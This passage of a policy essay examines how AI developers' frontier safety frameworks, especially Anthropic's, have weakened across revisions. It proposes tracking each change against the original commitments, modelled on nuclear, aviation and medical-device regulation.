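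The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta had each weakened or removed a commitment to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds, and described the changes as "moving the goalposts". Several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, which may have affected the grades, but it is fairly easy to check whether a company has removed a promise. The Axios account supports the claim that promises to pause have weakened across the industry. It doesn't give the old and new wording, however, so it doesn't show whether each company retreated in one step or through a series of small changes.

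Erosion could also spread from one company to another. Stelling and colleagues note that several developers measure their risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards collectively. Suppose two developers both start at 100 on a hypothetical scale of protection, and each allows itself to fall to 90% of the other's level. One drops to 90, the other to 81, and the first then to about 73. Both have followed their own rules, but they end up below 90 because each measures itself against the other's latest level.

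A commitment in Anthropic's appendix on competitors could work in the opposite direction. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, the company will make "a significant effort" to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

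## AI: judging a revision against the original commitment

Comparing the first version of Anthropic's policy with the latest shows most clearly how it has weakened. California, New York and the European Union all have rules on how developers revise their frontier safety frameworks, but none requires developers to compare the latest version with the first.

### What the rules require

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and its rules on frameworks have applied since January 2026. Section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code requires a large developer to publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version and "a justification for that modification".

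New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes a compromise that adopted much of the Californian text. The amended bill, on the New York State Senate's website, therefore has almost the same 30-day rule as California's. The act applies to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

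In both states the developer has to justify "that modification", so the natural comparison is with the version just before it. Neither rule addresses earlier changes or whether several immaterial edits can add up to a material one, and New York's list of definitions doesn't include "material". A developer that judged ten edits immaterial, one at a time, might never have to justify any of them. The 30 days also start with the modification, so the public may learn the reasons after the change is already in force. By contrast, the NRC and the FDA review a significant change before it happens.

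Penalties also seem to depend on the current version of a commitment. A developer has to comply with its framework, which presumably means the current one, so once it has properly revised a promise, breaking the old wording is no longer a violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation in California is still legally unclear.

In the European Union, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, a developer that signs the Code must add a changelog to every update of its framework, however small, and describe "how and why" the framework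 changed. It must also give the AI Office, the Commission's body for these rules, access to the unredacted text within five business days of approving it. At least once a year, the developer must assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed that framework since the last assessment.

The European changelog should capture small edits that the American laws might miss, but it also describes one update at a time. The public may never see it, because signatories only have to publish a summary of the framework, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks.

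The Code also requires the framework to be "at least state-of-the-art", which it defines as going beyond best practice, and this standard doesn't depend on any earlier version of the framework. A framework that never changes could therefore fall below the standard, much as an old aircraft design falls behind the FAA's latest requirements. But under the Code, best practice is whatever developers accept as the best methods at the time, so the standard might fall if they all abandoned a safeguard.

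These duties may not apply to the documents that most people read. Williams and Freund mention that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a similar document, its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers the Californian law and the European Code. A company could argue that its older, voluntary policy isn't the framework the law regulates, and revise it without giving the justification the law requires. It is uncertain whether regulators would accept this. With two documents, someone tracking a promise over time may find that its wording has moved from one to the other or disappeared from both.

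### Comparisons that come close

In an updated version of their study, Stelling and colleagues used the same criteria to score two successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. Each of the following edits lowered a score. In February 2025, xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards by attacking them, but in August it wrote only that it "may" give such experts unredacted documents. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. In the next version, it dropped the example and compared the pace with "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

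A researcher using fixed criteria could compare a developer's first framework with its tenth as easily as two neighbouring versions. Stelling and colleagues compared only neighbouring versions, and Google DeepMind's pair began with version 2.0. They argue for changelogs that give reasons and for a stated limit on acceptable risk, which would give outsiders a reference point for seeing when a framework has been weakened. This comes close to a test against the original version, but it wouldn't require a developer to account for the total change since its first framework.

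Other comparisons measure the current text against an outside list. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares several companies' frameworks with the measures in the European Code and gives the version and date of each. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks twelve policies for nine elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. Such lists are good at finding missing elements but poor at showing that an element has weakened, since an evaluation schedule counts as present whether the interval is three months or six. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy has all nine of METR's elements, although all four of the commitments traced earlier were by then weaker than in 2023.

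### A procedure built from the industrial cases

The following procedure is a construction from the nuclear, aviation and medical cases. It isn't an existing standard.

1. Choose a reference text, normally the first published version, and split it into commitments before anyone drafts a revision. Each entry includes the deadlines, exceptions and definitions that determine what the commitment requires. If one commitment depends on another, the record links them.
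2. After each revision, mark every commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved. "Moved" means that the text is now in another document or under another heading, and the entry has to state whether it still binds the developer.
3. Compare the current wording of each commitment with the reference as well as with the previous version, and total the changes since the reference.
4. List gains and losses separately. A developer can argue that a new report makes up for less frequent testing, but it has to make the argument openly and can't simply record "no overall change".
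5. Set a limit on the total in advance. Before a revision that passes the limit takes effect, the developer publishes a full justification. For every weakened commitment this gives the old and new wording, the reason, the evidence and the effect on linked commitments. It also assesses the combined effect.
6. Replace the reference only after people who didn't draft the revision have reviewed the justification. The first version stays in the record, and later reviews still report the distance from it.

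The third step follows the FDA's comparison with the last cleared device. The fourth addresses the NRC's worry that an improvement could hide a deterioration, and the fifth combines a cumulative assessment with something like the 75 rem guideline for accident doses. The sixth is stricter than the FDA's rule, under which each new clearance restarts the count. Like the UK regulator's proposal to compare changed aircraft with the original design, it keeps the first version as a point of comparison however many approvals follow.

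Somebody has to choose the limit. In the example below, a full justification is required if a commitment has disappeared or no longer binds the developer, or if at least two commitments are weaker than in the reference. These numbers are arbitrary, and although they may suit a list of four commitments, they would be far too strict for a list of forty.

### The four commitments under both tests

The table applies this limit to Anthropic's commitments on pausing, evaluation, the next safety level and attackers. The previous-version test counts only changes made in the latest revision, while the original-version test counts all changes since version 1.0, assuming no full review has replaced that version as the reference. The promise to pause counts as removed in version 3.0 because the remaining commitments to delay apply only in particular competitive situations.

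| Version | Changes since the previous version | Previous-version test | Changes since version 1.0 | Original-version test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Four weakened | Justification due | Four weakened | Justification due |
| 2.1 | Next safety level removed | Justification due | Three weakened, one removed | Justification due |
| 2.2 | Attackers weakened | Passes | Three weakened, one removed | Justification due |
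| 3.0 | Pausing removed, protection against states moved to a recommendation, next safety level weakened, evaluation mixed | Justification due | Two weakened, two removed | Justification due |
| 3.1 | None weakened | Passes | Two weakened, two removed | Justification due |
| 3.4 | Evaluation weakened | Passes | Two weakened, two removed | Justification due |

The tests must give the same result for version 2.0, because they compare the same two texts. They also give the same result for versions 2.1 and 3.0, each of which removed a commitment. Comparing version 2.1 with the previous version would have been enough to catch the removal, as long as the reviewer read the policy itself and not just Anthropic's summary of it.

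They differ on the small revisions, most importantly version 2.2. That version altered one footnote, and under the original-version test, this change would have required Anthropic to explain the weakening of all four commitments together in May 2025, nine months before it dropped the promise to pause.

Version 3.0 came with a detailed explanation. Williams and Freund cite a long post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the version's development. He described how much work the existing security standard had required and claimed that the highest level on RAND's scale isn't currently achievable. But the wider exception to the pause was by then sixteen months old, and Williams and Freund had to explain its history in their own footnote. A running record would have given every reader that history.

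The same revision shows why gains and losses need separate entries. "Mixed" in the table hides both a looser testing schedule and fuller disclosure, so a proper record would split the evaluation commitment in two. Williams and Freund think the new Risk Reports help compensate for the lost promise to pause. They may be right, but a report and a pause do different things, and under the fourth step the promise to pause would still be listed as removed.

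The last two rows may seem absurd, since version 3.1 weakened none of the four commitments and a clarifying note hardly needs a full justification. In practice, one thorough review would cover the accumulated changes and set a new reference. But if such reviews are frequent, the fixed baseline moves almost as fast as an ordinary one. For example, if versions 2.0 and 2.1 had each passed a review, version 2.2 would differ from its reference by only one footnote and would pass too. The procedure therefore records the distance from the first version even when no new justification is due.

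### The original may have been mistaken

Nobody had written a frontier safety framework before 2023, so the first one probably got some things wrong. Williams and Freund expect frameworks to keep changing as capabilities and risks grow, and they welcome Anthropic's willingness to revise its own. Stelling and colleagues accept that some weakened commitments may reflect what a company has learned. A procedure that treats the first version as the ideal would penalize companies for correcting mistakes.

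The original commitment is only a point of comparison, though, and a developer may change any part of it. The developer can justify a change by saying the original was wrong, if it explains what it has learned since. The NRC did much the same in 1999, when it replaced "any increase" with "more than a minimal increase" and publicly gave its reasons.

This answers most of the objection. But a list of weakened commitments looks bad even if every entry has a sound reason, and newspapers may report the number of entries without the reasons. Some developers would probably keep a useless rule to avoid adding an entry.

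### A weak first version makes a developer look steady

Judging revisions against the original commitment favors companies that promised almost nothing at the start, because they have almost nothing to weaken. If Cohere never changed its framework, which Stelling and colleagues scored lowest, its record would show no weakening, while Anthropic's would fill several pages. New developers could respond by promising as little as possible. Companies without a framework would have no record. According to METR, sixteen companies agreed in May 2024 to publish safety policies and four joined them later, but by December 2025 only twelve companies had published one.

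The best remedy is to report both how strong the framework is now and how far it has moved. The procedure measures only the movement, so a reviewer can assess the strength using the 65 criteria of Stelling and colleagues or the measures in the European Code. The FAA's rule on changed aircraft likewise took account of both revisions to the requirements and changes to the design.

The Code also sets some minimums that don't depend on what a developer first promised. For each main type of risk, signatories must define at least one measurable level that their model hasn't reached. They must specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders, and apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. These duties overlap with Anthropic's old commitments on the next safety level, attackers and the sixfold buffer, but they are less exact, since the Code asks only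 for an "appropriate" margin. The American laws require less, because they list the topics a framework must cover and leave the content largely to the developer.

### Text has no unit like rem

A nuclear licensee can add 20 rem to 25 and compare the total with 75, but a weaker exception and a longer testing interval have no common unit, so they can't be added. The table above counts each as one weakened commitment, and it gives the footnote about insiders the same weight as the original exception to the pause.

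Some parts of a framework have units. For example, a three-month period became six months, and a factor of six was removed. For the rest, a reviewer needs only the direction of the change, which is often easy to see. Changing "would" to "may", for instance, weakens a duty. The NRC's standard for a minimal increase is mostly qualitative too. Stelling and colleagues admit that their scoring of frameworks is subjective, but they published a quotation and their reasoning for each of 780 scores so that others can check them. Two people could also classify each revision independently and publish their disagreements.

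The totals can still change with the interpretation of a single edit. If the version 3.4 edit to Anthropic's threshold for AI progress only spelled out the intended meaning, the commitment is kept, but if it narrowed the threshold, two commitments weakened in that revision, and even the previous-version test would require a full justification. The totals also depend on how finely the text is split, since a vague commitment divided into three can be counted as weakened three times. The split therefore has to be fixed before the revision, and the list of changes is more reliable than the count.

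### A restructured document breaks the comparison

Marked-up comparisons are nearly useless after a complete rewrite such as version 3.0, because almost every line is new. The separate compliance frameworks make commitments even harder to trace, because a commitment can now move to a document with a different purpose and different readers.

A reviewer can avoid this problem by starting from the old commitments instead of the new text. For each commitment, the developer states where it appears now or that it has been removed. It makes sense for the developer to do this work because it knows what it meant to keep. An aircraft manufacturer likewise has to argue for keeping an old requirement. If the developer can't point to a passage, the commitment is recorded as removed.

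METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, shows that the necessary labelling is practical. It marks which passages come from the European Code, which from California's law and which from neither. A developer could similarly label each passage of a rewritten policy with the old commitment it came from.

Some commitments have no clear successor in the revision. Anthropic, for example, replaced tests specified in advance with an argument about each model. An argument might protect people better than a poor test, or it might be much easier to adjust to fit the conclusion the developer wants. The record should list the old commitment as removed and the new one as added, and leave it to the developer to argue that they are equivalent.

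### The same words may protect less as models improve

This is the most serious objection, because comparing the texts can't reveal the problem at all. As an invented example, suppose a developer promises to test its models every six months, and some measure of their capability doubles every year. Models then become about 1.4 times as capable between tests. If the doubling time falls to four months, they become 2.8 times as capable. The wording of the promise hasn't changed, but it now allows a larger increase in capability between tests. Likewise, security that was strong enough for last year's model may be too weak for one that more capable thieves want to steal.

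Commitments that refer to other companies can change in meaning in the same way. Stelling and colleagues note that Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely" enable a dangerous scenario. As rival models improve, fewer of Meta's models will meet that condition, even if Meta doesn't edit the text. OpenAI avoided this by using a fixed baseline in its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. According to METR, the threshold measures the help a model gives novices against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind also had a fixed baseline until it replaced the years 2020 to 2024 with "historical rates".

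Developers can write commitments whose requirements adjust as models advance. In METR's template, a developer runs light tests each time effective compute doubles, so faster progress leads to more frequent tests. A reviewer can also add the note "kept, but now weaker in effect" to the record when there is evidence for it. The yearly assessment under the European Code could supply some of that evidence, because signatories have to consider whether their framework is still adequate for the models they expect to have over the next 12 months. Without such an assessment, a record that lists many commitments as "kept" could be misleading.

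### Who could keep the record

The procedure doesn't require a regulator that licenses AI models. The developer can supply the list showing where each old commitment has gone, but it shouldn't classify its own changes. Williams and Freund report that a third party already checks once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedural commitments. The same reviewer could check the list.

An independent research group is the most natural choice to keep the record, since most of the material is public. The work is manageable, because if twelve developers each had forty commitments and revised their frameworks once a year, the group would have to classify 480 entries a year, fewer than the 780 scores that Stelling and colleagues published. The group would need to save its own copy of every version in case a company took old ones down. But it couldn't force a developer to justify anything,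 and it wouldn't see redacted passages.

Public bodies have some of that access. The EU's AI Office receives every version of a signatory's framework unredacted, so it will gradually collect the whole series and could compare the latest version with the first. Confidentiality rules would limit what it could publish, and it may receive less information from developers that haven't signed the Code.

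In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will administer the RAISE Act. From January 2028 the office must publish a yearly report, which can include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could include a table of weakened commitments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking power as broad. The department might be able to require each justification to also cover the changes since a developer's first framework, but nobody has tested this.

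The department would also have to decide which framework counts as the first. If it chose the one in force when the law takes effect in January 2027, Anthropic's record would not include the company's promise to pause, which the company dropped almost a year before that date.
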